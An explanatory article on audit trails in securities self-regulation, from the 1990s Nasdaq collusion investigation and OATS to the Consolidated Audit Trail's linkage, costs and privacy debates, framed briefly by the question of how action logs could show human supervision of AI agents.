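# Audit trails in self-regulation, from trade reporting to AI agent logs

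## What is an audit trail, and why do self-regulators need one?

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of actions, made as they happen, from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what and when. In a stock market, most of the actions concern orders. For example, a customer phones a broker at 10:02, the broker passes the order to a dealer at 10:03, and the dealer fills half of it at 10:04. Each step is recorded with a time and a name, so an outsider can later check the sequence against the rules.

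Self-regulatory bodies depend heavily on such records. A self-regulatory body is an industry organisation that writes and enforces rules for its own members, usually under a government agency. This supervising agency approves the body's rules and can discipline it. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). US securities law calls these bodies self-regulatory organizations (SROs). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that each SRO must enforce the securities statute, the SEC's rules and its own rules against its members.

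A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval or review of something, such as a branch manager's initials on a list of the day's trades. Supervision means that a person with the authority to intervene examines what an employee or a piece of software does, in time and with enough information to change it, as when a manager reads a trader's orders while they can still be cancelled. A manager who initials last month's list without reading it has signed off on the trades but has not supervised them.

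The software in question is increasingly an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools. An agent handling a refund might look up the purchase, check the shop's policy and then issue the payment. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permissions and can write logs. It might, for example, hold any payment above $500 until an employee approves it. The action log records the agent's tool calls, their parameters and results, and any human approvals. For the refund, it would include the payment tool's name, the amount, the time, the outcome and the employee who approved it. Some people have proposed a self-regulatory body for AI, and it is a new question whether such a body could tell from these logs that humans really supervised the agents. Securities regulators have decades of practice with an older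 version of this question, about traders.

An audit trail is part of the evidence examined in an audit, which usually takes place after the event and often covers only a sample. The trail exists whether or not anyone audits it. It also differs from a firm's ordinary records, such as invoices and account statements, which the firm keeps in whatever format suits it to get paid and to know what it owns. An account statement can accurately show that a customer bought 1,000 shares at $20 but omit when the order arrived, how long it waited and what the firm traded for itself in the meantime. Most of the rules about fair treatment of customers concern those details.

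### The Nasdaq investigation

The modern American audit trail for stock orders came out of a scandal in the 1990s. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the firms that traded on it. Nasdaq was the second largest stock market in the United States, with 400 million shares traded on a typical day. It was a dealer market, in which firms called market makers posted a price at which they would buy a stock, the bid, and a higher price at which they would sell it, the ask. The gap between one firm's bid and ask is the dealer spread. The gap between the best bid and the best ask across all firms is the inside spread, and it is the one that matters to customers, because most small orders trade at those two prices.

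Nasdaq prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study showing that dealers in many Nasdaq stocks hardly ever used the odd eighths, and suggesting that they were implicitly colluding to keep spreads wide. Lawsuits and newspaper investigations followed, and the SEC opened a formal inquiry that autumn. In August 1996 it published a report (SEC 1996) describing the dealers' pricing convention. If dealers in a stock were posting spreads of three quarters of a dollar or more, they were to quote only in even eighths, so the inside spread could never fall below 25 cents. If their spreads were narrower, they could use every eighth, and the inside spread could fall to 12.5 cents. For someone buying and immediately reselling 1,000 shares at the posted prices, the difference between those minimums is $125.

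More than 80% of the 3,200 or so domestic stocks in Nasdaq's top tier fitted the rule before May 1994. That doesn't prove anybody enforced it, since prices cluster on round numbers in many markets. Christie and Schultz also lacked data on individual dealers' spreads, which determined the increment traders were supposed to use. The SEC had that data, and it could compare Nasdaq quotes with the same market makers' prices for the same stocks on Instinet, an anonymous electronic system whose prices the general public did not see. On Instinet they used odd and even eighths almost equally, which makes the Nasdaq pattern hard to explain by round-number clustering alone.

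Brokerage firms recorded their traders' telephone lines, and the SEC subpoenaed the tapes and listened to thousands of hours of them. Traders also testified that anyone who posted an odd eighth in the wrong stock could expect complaining calls from competitors, and sometimes a refusal to trade. One said the calls had influenced him as a junior trader because he wanted to be accepted. Dealers could behave this way without conspiring at the outset. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers in its parallel case, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), which named 24 market makers, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that.

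The tapes also exposed agreements to falsify the public record of trades. Nasdaq dealers had to report each trade within 90 seconds and mark any report that came later. Reporting a large trade can move the price, so a dealer who delays the report can keep trading with people who don't know about the trade. A delay can also hide a markup from a customer, as in a series of trades in PXRE Corp. shares that the SEC reconstructed. On 22 June 1994, three market makers passed 20,000 shares from one firm's customer to another's. The third dealer did not want its customer, the final buyer, to see the true sequence of trades, so it arranged for the other two to hold back their reports.

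| Trade, in true order | Price | Executed (approx.) | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer 1 buys from its customer | $24 1/2 | 12:15 | 12:25:01 |
| Dealer 1 sells to dealer 2 | $24 9/16 | 12:18 | 12:28:00 |
| Dealer 2 sells to dealer 3 | $24 19/32 | 12:23 | 1:26:12 |
| Dealer 3 sells to its customer | $24 11/16 | 12:24 | 12:24:51 |

The last trade appeared first on the public tape. The buyer paid $3,750 more for the block than the seller had received about nine minutes earlier, and none of the three late reports was marked late. The plan still partly failed, because dealer 1 had promised to wait only ten minutes and dealer 2 had not passed that on. The first of the cheaper trades appeared ten seconds after dealer 3's own report, and dealer 3 complained to dealer 2 that his customer would be furious.

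In another recorded call, reproduced in an appendix to the SEC's report, a trader asks his counterpart to delay reporting a trade: "don't print it for, for a few minutes." The call was at about 3:54 p.m., and the trade report arrived at 4:01:40, after the market had closed. Anyone with only the trade reports would have seen an ordinary late trade in this case and, in the PXRE case, three trades that seemed to have been reported on time.

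Between February and December 1994, dealers marked 3.6% of all Nasdaq trades as late, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. To find late trades that dealers had not marked, SEC staff examined trades between two firms where both had submitted a time. The second firm cannot confirm a trade before it happens, so if its confirmation came more than 90 seconds before the first firm's report, the report was late even if it was not marked late. By that test, 6.7% of the sampled trades were late and unmarked. The rate rose with trade size, from 4.6% for trades of 501 to 1,000 shares to 11.7% for those of 10,000 or more. Because dealers have more reason to hide large trades, the SEC took this pattern as a reason to suspect that some of the delay was deliberate. It traced part of the marked lateness in very small trades to operational problems at a few firms.

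### What the investigators could not reconstruct

The NASD already had a limited computerised audit trail, and the SEC based its statistics on it. The trail was weakest on what happened before a trade, when an order came in and a dealer decided what to do with it. To examine that stage, investigators had to use order tickets, the slips on which a firm records a customer's order and when it was executed.

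The last part of the appendix, headed "The Audit Trail", lists the problems. Tickets were too often unavailable or hard to retrieve. Their time stamps were often too unreliable to show whether a firm had obeyed the rules, and one firm's stamps left out the seconds. Trading desks documented telephone orders poorly, although a significant part of Nasdaq's business came in by telephone. Elsewhere in the appendix, the SEC reports that many tickets had the wrong execution time, some had no execution time, and firms could not produce tickets for a number of trades.

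These clerical faults can make it impossible to tell whether a firm broke a rule. If a ticket is stamped 12:15 with no seconds and the report came at 12:16:45, the delay was somewhere between 46 and 105 seconds, so nobody can tell whether the firm met the 90-second deadline. The firm quote rule obliges a dealer to trade at its posted price unless it changed the price before the order arrived. When a dealer refuses a customer's telephone order, the customer's case therefore depends on whether the call came before the price change. Without a reliable time for the call, the dealer's word settles it.

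The SEC argued that only automated surveillance could keep up with trading. The NASD's examiners visited firms and compared small samples of hand-stamped tickets with the times of trade reports. Hundreds of millions of shares were trading every day through firms across the country, and the samples were too small to reveal a pattern at any one firm. The examiners also looked only for trades more than two minutes late, when the limit was ninety seconds. Automated surveillance needs a computerised record that follows each order from the moment the customer places it to its execution.

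Regulators, on Nasdaq or elsewhere, can enforce a rule about conduct only as far as the conduct leaves a record they can read. The rule to report trades within 90 seconds was harder to enforce at a firm whose clock stamps had no seconds, and harder still at a firm that could not find the ticket. Access to the record matters as much as its existence. Even accurate paper tickets were of little use to the NASD while they sat in hundreds of separate offices.

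Bad paperwork was only part of the problem, because the NASD also failed to act on evidence it had. Its trading committee discussed the pricing convention in June 1990, with surveillance staff in the room, and decided to leave the matter to a traders' association. A memorandum describing the convention and the peer pressure behind it reached the NASD's top management in 1992, but no investigation followed. The SEC found numerous reporting violations in data that the NASD could readily have analysed itself. When the NASD did impose sanctions, they were usually light. Of the 367 trade-reporting cases that ended in a sanction between July 1990 and June 1994, 34 brought a fine. On one tape, an NASD surveillance supervisor advises a trader to change the reported time of a trade so that it would no longer appear to fall within a trading halt.

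The SEC attributed much of this to the influence of the market makers, who filled the NASD's committees. A good audit trail does not remove that influence, but it makes the neglect easier for a supervising agency to demonstrate. Here the SEC needed more than eighteen months of subpoenas, testimony and tapes to do so. The NASD also kept poor records of its own decisions. It routinely excused market makers from the penalty for withdrawing their quotes but kept no adequate database of the excuses, so it could not spot firms that asked for them too often or check whether its staff were granting them properly.

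### The settlement and the Order Audit Trail System

The SEC and the NASD settled on 8 August 1996. The SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings of misconduct. The SEC said it did not seek a fine because the NASD had authorised $25 million, and committed a further $75 million over the next five years, for surveillance systems, including a better audit trail, and for more examiners and enforcement staff. The NASD also agreed to give public and non-industry members at least half the seats on its board, and to give its regulatory staff sole discretion over whom to investigate.

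The seventh of fourteen undertakings required the NASD to build an audit trail that could be used to reconstruct the market promptly. The NASD had 24 months to do so, unless the SEC set another date. The trail had to start at the first contact between broker and customer and follow each order until it was executed or failed to execute, so telephone orders had to be documented too. Firms across the market also had to synchronise the clocks they used for time stamps, because otherwise two firms could record the same trade in good faith and still show events in a different order.

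The result was the Order Audit Trail System, or OATS, whose rules the SEC approved on 6 March 1998 (NASD, *Notice to Members 98-33*, 1998). Market makers and electronic trading networks had to start reporting the electronic orders they received by 1 March 1999, nearly seven months after the original 24-month deadline, and all electronic orders followed by 1 August (NASD, *Notice to Members 98-73*, 1998). Separate rule changes were designed to integrate the new order data with the trade reports that firms were already sending to another system (NASD, *Notice to Members 98-82*, 1998). FINRA retired OATS in 2021 in favour of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database covering the whole US market in stocks and listed options.

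The Justice Department asked for a different kind of record from the 24 firms it had sued. Its proposed order would make each firm appoint a compliance officer to listen to tapes of its traders' calls, and would let department officials turn up unannounced and listen in. A regulator with synchronised clocks and a record of each order's life should be able to see that the PXRE reports were late and out of sequence, but those records would not include the promise to hold the reports back, which was made over the telephone.

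## How does the Consolidated Audit Trail reconstruct an order?

Until 2011, OATS covered only Nasdaq-listed and over-the-counter stocks, and some other markets kept their own trails. The New York Stock Exchange built its Order Tracking System after a 1999 SEC case over its failure to police floor brokers. Four options exchanges settled another case in 2000 and had to build the Consolidated Options Audit Trail System, or COATS. Some stock exchanges had no dedicated audit trail and only asked members to keep the books and records that federal law requires.

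By 2010 one order could pass through several of these markets within seconds. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), which proposed a single database, explains why such an order was hard to trace. Each exchange gave the order its own number and didn't have to keep the number another exchange had used. The New York exchange's trail recorded that an order had left for another market but not what happened to it there. OATS likewise stopped tracking an order when a FINRA member sent it to an exchange, although FINRA could match its data with Nasdaq's. Each trail also had its own fields and format, so an investigator couldn't simply combine two files and sort them by time.

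None of the trails identified the customer or the account. To find the customer, investigators used "blue sheets", trading records that the SEC and the exchanges request from brokers. Blue sheets listed accounts but not the time of each trade, so investigators had to match them to the exact times in the audit trails. Large traders made the match harder by spreading their orders over several accounts and brokers, which is legal. SEC staff would start from a daily summary of which clearing firms (the firms that settle trades) had handled a stock, ask those firms which brokers had traded it, and then go back to the brokers for times and customers. Finding the customer behind a particular trade could take from days to months.

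On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash, and the SEC had to work out what had happened across the whole market. Blue sheets suit narrow investigations and are much less useful for many stocks at a time of peak trading. On 26 May, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, arguing that it would have made reconstructing the day considerably faster. The SEC was making the case for its own rule, but the claim is plausible because so much of the work lay in requesting and matching data. The proposed database would still not have covered the whole event, because it included stocks and listed options but not stock-index futures, which trade on separate markets and are closely tied to share prices.

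In 2003, before the crash, Nasdaq had already asked the SEC to make every exchange that traded its stocks adopt a trail identical to OATS. The exchanges already pooled some data, but it arrived two days late, identified only clearing firms and was timestamped by unsynchronised clocks. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs supported a uniform trail. Goldman argued that once a broker has built a reporting system, it can send the same data to another regulator at little cost, but sending it in a different format is expensive. The New York Stock Exchange preferred to link the existing trails. In 2010 the SEC considered standardising the old trails or giving every regulator access to all of them, but rejected both options because investigators would still have had to consult several databases.

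In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to jointly design a Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and submit a plan for it. The SEC approved their plan, the CAT NMS ("national market system") Plan, in November 2016, and in 2020 it allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases. FINRA retired OATS on 1 September 2021, after determining that its members were reporting effectively and that the CAT data met its standards. On 15 July 2024, 14 years after the SEC proposed the rule, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that they had fully implemented the CAT.

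### What firms report, and when

The CAT is a central database outside the firm, to which all firms must report. They can send data in a range of formats, so the operator has to standardise it before regulators use it. The basic unit is the event, which is one thing that happens to an order. A firm reports an event when it receives or originates an order, routes it elsewhere, accepts one routed from another firm, changes it, cancels it or executes it. After the trade, an allocation record shows which accounts received the shares, which matters when a fund manager has placed one order for several clients. Exchanges report what happens on their own systems. Unlike blue sheets, the CAT therefore includes orders that never led to a trade.

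The record of a new order includes the stock's symbol, the price and size, whether the customer is buying or selling, how long the order stays open and any special instructions. It also includes a code that identifies the account but must not be the customer's account number. A routing record adds identifiers for the sender and the receiver. For telephone orders, which caused so much trouble in the Nasdaq investigation, firms can mark an event as manual and give a separate time for its entry into an electronic system.

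The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) allows time stamps down to the nanosecond, a billionth of a second, but a time stamp that precise can still be inaccurate. The plan approved in 2016 let brokers' clocks differ from the national time standard by up to 50 milliseconds, or by up to a second if a clock stamped only manual orders. Exchanges had to keep theirs within 100 microseconds, which is 500 times tighter than the 50-millisecond limit.

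The deadlines run from the trading day, which for brokers starts and ends at 4:15 p.m., so an order that arrives at 5 p.m. on Monday belongs to Tuesday. The SEC gives the current timetable in its 2026 release. For an order placed on Monday morning, it works like this:

- By 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the firms report their events.
- By noon on Tuesday, FINRA CAT, the company that runs the database, checks the reports and tells firms about errors.
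- By 8 a.m. on Wednesday, regulators can use the raw data.
- By 8 a.m. on Thursday, firms send their corrections.
- By 8 a.m. on the sixth day after the trade, regulators have the corrected data with each order's events joined together.

Some records are incomplete when a firm first sends them. If a new customer places an order before the broker has created an account number, the broker can enter "PENDING" in place of the account code. Since September 2025 the system has treated that entry as an error, which the broker must fix by the Thursday deadline.

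The SEC originally proposed real-time reporting, which would have let regulators watch manipulation across markets as it happened. Under the current timetable, they study it afterwards. An exchange can still watch its own market through its data feeds, but those feeds cannot show an order's whole path through other firms.

### One order in nine records

Worked examples show firms how to report orders. The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025) begins with a firm's own order that goes to an exchange and trades there. Real orders are often more complicated. The Plan's *Phase 2d Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* page lists 19 versions of the examples between February 2021 and July 2026.

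This invented example leaves out most of the fields. A customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares of XYZ at no more than $20. The broker sends 600 to an exchange called East and 400 to one called West. East fills all 600. West fills 150, and about five seconds later the customer cancels the rest.

| Record | Reported by | Event | Seconds after 10:00 | Shares | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
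| 1 | Broker | Receives order | 0.000 | 1,000 | Order B1 |
| 2 | Broker | Routes to East | 0.010 | 600 | Order B1, route R1 |
| 3 | Broker | Routes to West | 0.011 | 400 | Order B1, route R2 |
| 4 | East | Accepts order | 0.012 | 600 | Route R1, order E7 |
| 5 | West | Accepts order | 0.014 | 400 | Route R2, order W4 |
| 6 | East | Executes | 0.020 | 600 | Order E7 |
| 7 | West | Executes | 0.150 | 150 | Order W4 |
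| 8 | Broker | Receives request to cancel | 5.000 | 250 | Order B1 |
| 9 | West | Cancels | 5.006 | 250 | Order W4 |

No identifier appears in all nine records. The broker uses B1 for the order, East uses E7 for its part, and West uses W4 for its part. Linkage means joining records from different firms and systems into the history of one order, and the CAT does this with a "daisy chain", the plan's term. B1 links the customer's order to both routes. R1 appears in both the broker's routing record and East's acceptance, which links the two, and E7 links that acceptance to East's execution. R2 and W4 link West's records in the same way.

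The database then gives all nine records a common CAT-Order-ID, so a regulator can retrieve the whole history at once. The quantities also provide a check, since the 600 shares the customer bought on East, the 150 bought on West and the 250 cancelled add up to the original 1,000.

Another broker might use a label like R1 on the same day, so the label alone can't identify a route. In simplified form, the system compares the date, stock, sender, receiver and route label, and both firms must have reported the same values. The values are case sensitive, so "R1" and "r1" don't match. A firm can also have more than one identifier. The CAT NMS Plan's specification gives the example of a broker known as BDAO on one exchange and BDA on another. If the broker reports a route under one name and the receiving firm reports the order under the other, the link fails. Firms are supposed to agree on the identifier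 beforehand, and each broker has a published default for when they haven't.

Suppose West fails to report its acceptance, record 5. Then nothing connects R2 to W4. The broker's records show 400 shares going to West with no result, while West's records show 150 shares bought and 250 cancelled for an order with no known source. A regulator who looked up the customer's order would find 600 shares filled and 400 unaccounted for, and might suspect the broker of neglecting them. Because the broker and the exchange each had to report the handover, FINRA CAT can flag the unmatched route, and West can supply the missing record before the correction deadline. This check cannot detect a telephone order that the broker never writes down, because such an order leaves no unmatched record.

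Some traders regard the double reporting as waste. The trade association FIA Principal Traders Group has urged the SEC to stop requiring brokers to report orders and cancellations that exchanges also report. In its 2026 release, the SEC asks whether one-sided reporting would be less accurate. The SEC has already ended one kind of duplicate reporting, which covers the settings on a broker's connection to an exchange. One such setting prevents the exchange from passing the broker's orders on to another market. In 2023, the SEC exempted senders from reporting six of these settings for orders sent to exchanges, and in January 2026 it extended the exemption to the rest. The receiver must still report them. The SEC judged that having both firms report the settings wasn't worth the cost and technical difficulty.

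Removing the brokers' routing records altogether would be a bigger loss, because without record 3, an investigator looking for the 400 missing shares would not know to start with West. How much this matters depends on how often exchanges make such mistakes. If they almost never do, the brokers' duplicates are an expensive protection against a rare problem.

An inaccurate clock can make events appear out of order. Suppose all nine records are present but the broker's clock is 20 milliseconds fast, well within the tolerance. The broker appears to route the first 600 shares at 0.030 seconds, 18 milliseconds after East accepted them. West appears to cancel the last 250 shares before the broker received the customer's request. The records still link, because the shared keys use the date and not the time of day. An investigator can tell that a clock is wrong, because an exchange cannot accept an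 order before the broker sends it.

The error is much harder to notice when comparing separate orders. Suppose another desk at the same firm, with an accurate clock, bought XYZ for the firm itself at 0.010 seconds, 10 milliseconds after the customer's order arrived. The desk may have been trading ahead of the customer. But the fast clock stamped the customer's order at 0.020, so the firm seems to have bought before it knew about the order. When each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, regulators cannot tell from two timestamps less than 100 milliseconds apart which event came first.

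### Searching the linked data

The plan approved in 2016 anticipated 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion in a year of 252 trading days. The CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total was more than ten times the forecast. Trading grew more than the SEC expected, and options quotes grew fastest. According to SEC staff, the main feed for options prices carried 8.8 billion quotes on the median day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. People can read only a tiny fraction of the CAT's records, so programs have to select which records they see.

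Such a program looks for practices like layering, in which a trader places several orders to mislead others about supply or demand, trades on the other side of the market, and then cancels the misleading orders. Spoofing is closely related but may involve only one deceptive order.

Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares of XYZ for slightly more than anyone is offering to pay. She enters an order to sell at $20.03, and over the next half second she places five orders to buy 2,000 shares each, all at $20.00 or less. Other traders see demand for 10,000 more shares and raise their bids. Someone buys her 1,000 shares at $20.03, and within 300 milliseconds she cancels all five buy orders. If she would otherwise have sold at $20.00, she has gained $30, and she can repeat the trick hundreds of times a day.

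The blue sheets would contain only the sale of 1,000 shares at $20.03, which looks ordinary. They cover executed trades but leave out the orders, changes and cancellations that make up the rest of the scheme. Regulators use the CAT to investigate layering and spoofing because it includes those events.

A simple surveillance program could first collect all the events for one customer in one stock. For each sale, it would search the preceding few seconds for buy orders and the following few seconds for their cancellation. It would then calculate how large the buy orders were compared with the sale, how much of them the customer cancelled, and how quickly. In this case the buy orders were ten times the size of the sale, the trader bought nothing, and she cancelled everything in under a third of a second. The program would also search for the reverse pattern, in which a customer places sell orders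 just before a purchase and cancels them just after.

One such episode proves very little. Dealers continually withdraw orders as prices change, and a dealer who has just sold shares may have a good reason to rethink her bids. A recurring pattern is stronger evidence. If the trader cancels her buy orders after nearly every sale but leaves them alone when the price moves and she hasn't sold anything, the innocent explanation becomes harder to believe. The program's thresholds involve a trade-off. If it flags every cancellation within a second of a trade, investigators will have too many honest dealers to review, but if it requires twenty repetitions in a day, a patient manipulator can avoid being flagged by stopping at nineteen.

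This search depends on all the links described above. If the trader places her buy orders through one broker and her sale through another, neither broker can find the pattern in its own records, and neither can two exchanges that each receive half of it. The CAT's coded customer identifier lets regulators join the halves. If the cancellation records were missing, the five buy orders would look like genuine offers that stayed open. Clock errors matter less here, because 300 milliseconds is well above the 100 milliseconds by which two brokers' timestamps can differ. If the trader cancelled within 40 milliseconds, investigators would do better to rely on the exchanges' more accurate clocks.

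The same method works for other schemes spread across markets. In a wash sale, for example, someone trades with themselves to make a stock look actively traded. The SEC warned in its 2010 proposal that a trader could hide this by executing parts of the scheme on different exchanges. With linked data, a program can look for purchases and sales that lead back to the same customer.

### What the linked data leaves out

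The CAT does not record traders' reasons for their actions. A cancellation looks the same in the data whether the trader planned it from the start or changed her mind when the price moved. A pattern of repeated cancellations can make an innocent explanation very unlikely, but investigators have to find direct evidence of intent in messages, recorded calls, testimony or the design of the trader's software.

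The CAT also leaves out most of what people say to each other. Some options exchanges still have trading floors where brokers and dealers call out orders and quotes. The exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to exclude this speech permanently, but in June 2025 the SEC agreed to exclude it only until 31 July 2030. Opponents of reporting had suggested that every floor participant might have to hire a full-time employee to do it. The SEC thought there were cheaper ways, partly because floor traders already carry electronic devices and much of the relevant information is already in a system. It did not think the exchanges had shown a need for a permanent exception.

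The electronic record has gaps too. When an investor asks several dealers for a price, some reply with quotes that they must confirm before a trade can happen. Since January 2026 firms have not had to report these replies. A regulator can still follow the orders that come after a successful quote, but the record is missing the replies that did not lead to an order.

The CAT also does not show whether a supervisor looked at an order. The CAT NMS Plan's specification has dozens of event types, from a new order to the final allocation of shares, but none for a manager's review. If a manager watched the layering trader's orders as she placed them, the CAT records would be the same as if the manager had not, unless the manager changed or cancelled an order. Even then, the records would not show that the manager was the reason.

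## Who should hold the records, the firm or a central repository?

The CAT does not record whether a manager reviewed an order, so a regulator who wants to know has to ask the firm. A brokerage firm keeps its emails, customer files and sign-offs on its own systems and hands them over on request. This is the oldest arrangement, and it works only if the firm keeps honest records and gives them up. A central repository such as the CAT holds a copy outside the firm's control, but it is expensive and puts the whole market's orders in one place. In a third arrangement, the firm keeps the records but deposits a short digest of them with an outsider, who can then tell whether the firm has changed them.

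### Records the firm keeps

Two SEC rules cover most of what US brokers must keep. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them and in what form. A firm must keep its daily record of trades for six years, and its order tickets and business messages for three. It must keep them easily accessible for the first two years.

From 1997, a firm that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, such as an optical disc that can be written only once. The industry calls this WORM, for "write once, read many". A firm that wanted to change an order's recorded arrival time from 10:02 to 10:05 could add a second record but could not remove the first. WORM storage suits an archive better than a working system, which has to change its records whenever a customer moves house or amends an order. Many firms therefore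 kept a second copy of their records in WORM storage just for regulators.

In October 2022 the SEC allowed firms to instead use a system that permits changes, as long as the system logs the time of each change or deletion and, where applicable, who made it, and the firm can recreate the original record. An examiner looking at the order above would see 10:05, plus an entry showing that on Thursday afternoon a named employee changed the time from 10:02. The examiner learns more than from a frozen copy but has to trust the firm more, because the firm runs the system that writes the log, and an administrator with enough access might be able to alter both the record and the log.

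Neither a firm's archive nor a central repository, however secure, can give regulators a message that never reached it. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted that its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had not kept those messages. Some of those employees were supervisors who were supposed to enforce the firm's policy against this. The firm paid the SEC $125 million.

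A firm can also refuse to hand over the records it has. Before the 2022 change, a broker with electronic records had to give an outside company access to them, and that company promised the SEC it would produce them if the broker did not. A broker can now name one of its own senior executives instead. This is cheaper and keeps another company away from customers' data, but that executive works for the firm that might want to withhold the records.

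Firms also hold the blue sheets, the trading records that investigators used before the CAT. The SEC traces the name to the colour of the paper questionnaires it once sent to brokers. As trading grew in the late 1980s, the SEC and the self-regulatory bodies replaced the paper with a standard electronic format, but brokers still answer requests one at a time. The regulator asks about a stock and a range of dates, and each broker extracts the matching trades from its own files. The broker therefore learns which stock the regulator is interested in, and the regulator relies on the broker to find every match.

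Requests work well when a regulator already knows whom to ask. Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for investors, counts over 3,300 broker-dealers in the United States and argues that the SEC can oversee them only through a database like the CAT. That claim is too strong, since regulators brought cases for decades without one, but the CAT has helped to find schemes that would have been hard to see from one firm's files. In a 2022 case cited by CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA own the database, the SEC used CAT data to uncover several years of front-running, with illegal profits of at least $47 million. Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit when that order moves the price.

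### What the central repository costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The budget for 2025 was over $248 million. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) puts the first budget for 2026 at roughly $156 million, which the exchanges and FINRA had cut to about $147 million by March. These figures exclude what brokers and exchanges spend on their own reporting systems.

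The growth in trading is more than enough to explain the overrun. According to CAT LLC, the database received an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times the SEC's 2016 forecast, with a peak of 1.1 trillion. On the 2016 figures, the CAT would have cost about $3.80 per million records. If trading continues at the first-quarter rate, it will cost about 74 cents per million in 2026. Computing has become cheaper since 2016, so the lower cost per record doesn't prove that the CAT was run efficiently. The budget fell by about $102 million between 2025 and 2026 while trading grew, which suggests that some of the earlier spending was avoidable.

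Much of the saving comes from keeping less data. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the CAT to delete most data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months. CAT LLC expects these and two smaller retention cuts to save between $23.5 million and $32 million a year. The same order lets the CAT give regulators the data a day later, which saves only $1.5 million to $2 million.

Shorter retention makes old misconduct harder to prove. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it may now open a case in the fourth year and find that the CAT no longer has the orders. The firm will still have its own record of its trades, which it must keep for six years under Rule 17a-4, but that record doesn't include the cancelled orders that reveal layering. A scheme that lasts several years, like the one in the front-running case, also becomes harder to trace back to its start.

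### Who pays, and who decides

Firms pay for their own archives, but the cost of a shared database has to be split, and the CAT's owners and users have fought for years over how to do it. The exchanges and FINRA built it with $915 million of interest-free loans, part of which they expected to recover from brokers. In 2023 the SEC approved fees based on the number of shares traded, with brokers paying two thirds and the self-regulatory bodies one third. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, a trade group, challenged the decision in court.

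On 25 July 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the SEC's approval. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains that the court found two faults: the SEC had not justified letting the self-regulatory bodies pass their third on to brokers as well, and it had left the CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The court did not object to the formula itself. It delayed the effect of its ruling so that the CAT would not immediately lose its funding. The ruling took effect on 1 December, a few days after CAT LLC stopped billing brokers.

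CAT LLC warned that without a new funding model, the database might stop operating. In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar set of fees, but only until 31 March 2028, because it was still reviewing the whole system. FINRA and the exchange operator Cboe, both part-owners of the CAT, opposed the new model.

Brokers mainly complain that the people who decide what the CAT collects don't pay for it. SIFMA (2026), the leading trade association for US brokers, says brokers pay 80% or more of the costs, because they also fund FINRA and so cover its share. Brokers have no vote on the committee that runs the CAT. FINRA has one vote out of 28, although it does most of the surveillance across markets, and three companies that each own several exchanges can dominate the voting. SIFMA regards the SEC as the biggest user and the real decision-maker, and says it has no incentive to limit the database while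 others pay.

SIFMA's argument fits what happened, though it has an obvious interest in having others pay. For years the SEC could demand more data without having to fund it, and the large cost cuts came only after brokers had challenged the funding model in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), SEC chairman Paul Atkins mentioned the court's decision when he announced cost reductions that September.

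### Personal data in the repository

The CAT plan that the SEC approved in 2016 would have collected customers' Social Security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses. In 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect individuals' Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and allowed the CAT to delete the personal data it had already collected, along with the names and addresses of companies and foreign customers.

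These changes address part of the civil-liberties case against the CAT. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that conservative critics consider its collection of personal data invasive. Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto to which Atkins contributed, called for abolishing the CAT. A blue-sheet request usually starts with a suspicious event, such as a sharp rise in a company's share price the day before a takeover, whereas the CAT collects everyone's orders before anyone is under suspicion. On this view, the government should need a reason to gather someone's trading records, even if it promises to look at them responsibly.

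Satisfying that objection makes it hard to find manipulation that nobody has reported. The search for layering described in the previous section scans every customer's orders, most of them innocent. Even without names, the CAT's coded customer identifier lets an official follow one person's trades across all their brokers. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, considers this the database's core function. The SEC kept the code, although dropping it would have saved at least $6.5 million a year in cloud costs.

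An official who wants the name behind a code must now ask a broker, as with a blue sheet. The request leaves a record outside the government, which makes casual snooping riskier. Because regulators must get names from brokers, they also still need the older blue sheet system. SIFMA wants the SEC to abolish blue sheets for stocks and listed options and build a secure central system for asking brokers to identify accounts that the CAT has flagged. The orders would stay in the repository, while the firms would keep the names.

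A thief who copied the CAT database would no longer get investors' names and addresses, but the remaining data would still be valuable. Months of a fund's orders could reveal how it trades, and a competitor could use that without knowing the fund's name. A break-in at one broker, by contrast, exposes only that broker's customers. Government custody doesn't remove the danger. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its database of company filings the year before. SIFMA has asked the SEC to return to the stricter CAT security rules it proposed in 2020 but never adopted.

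### The SEC's proposal to run the CAT itself

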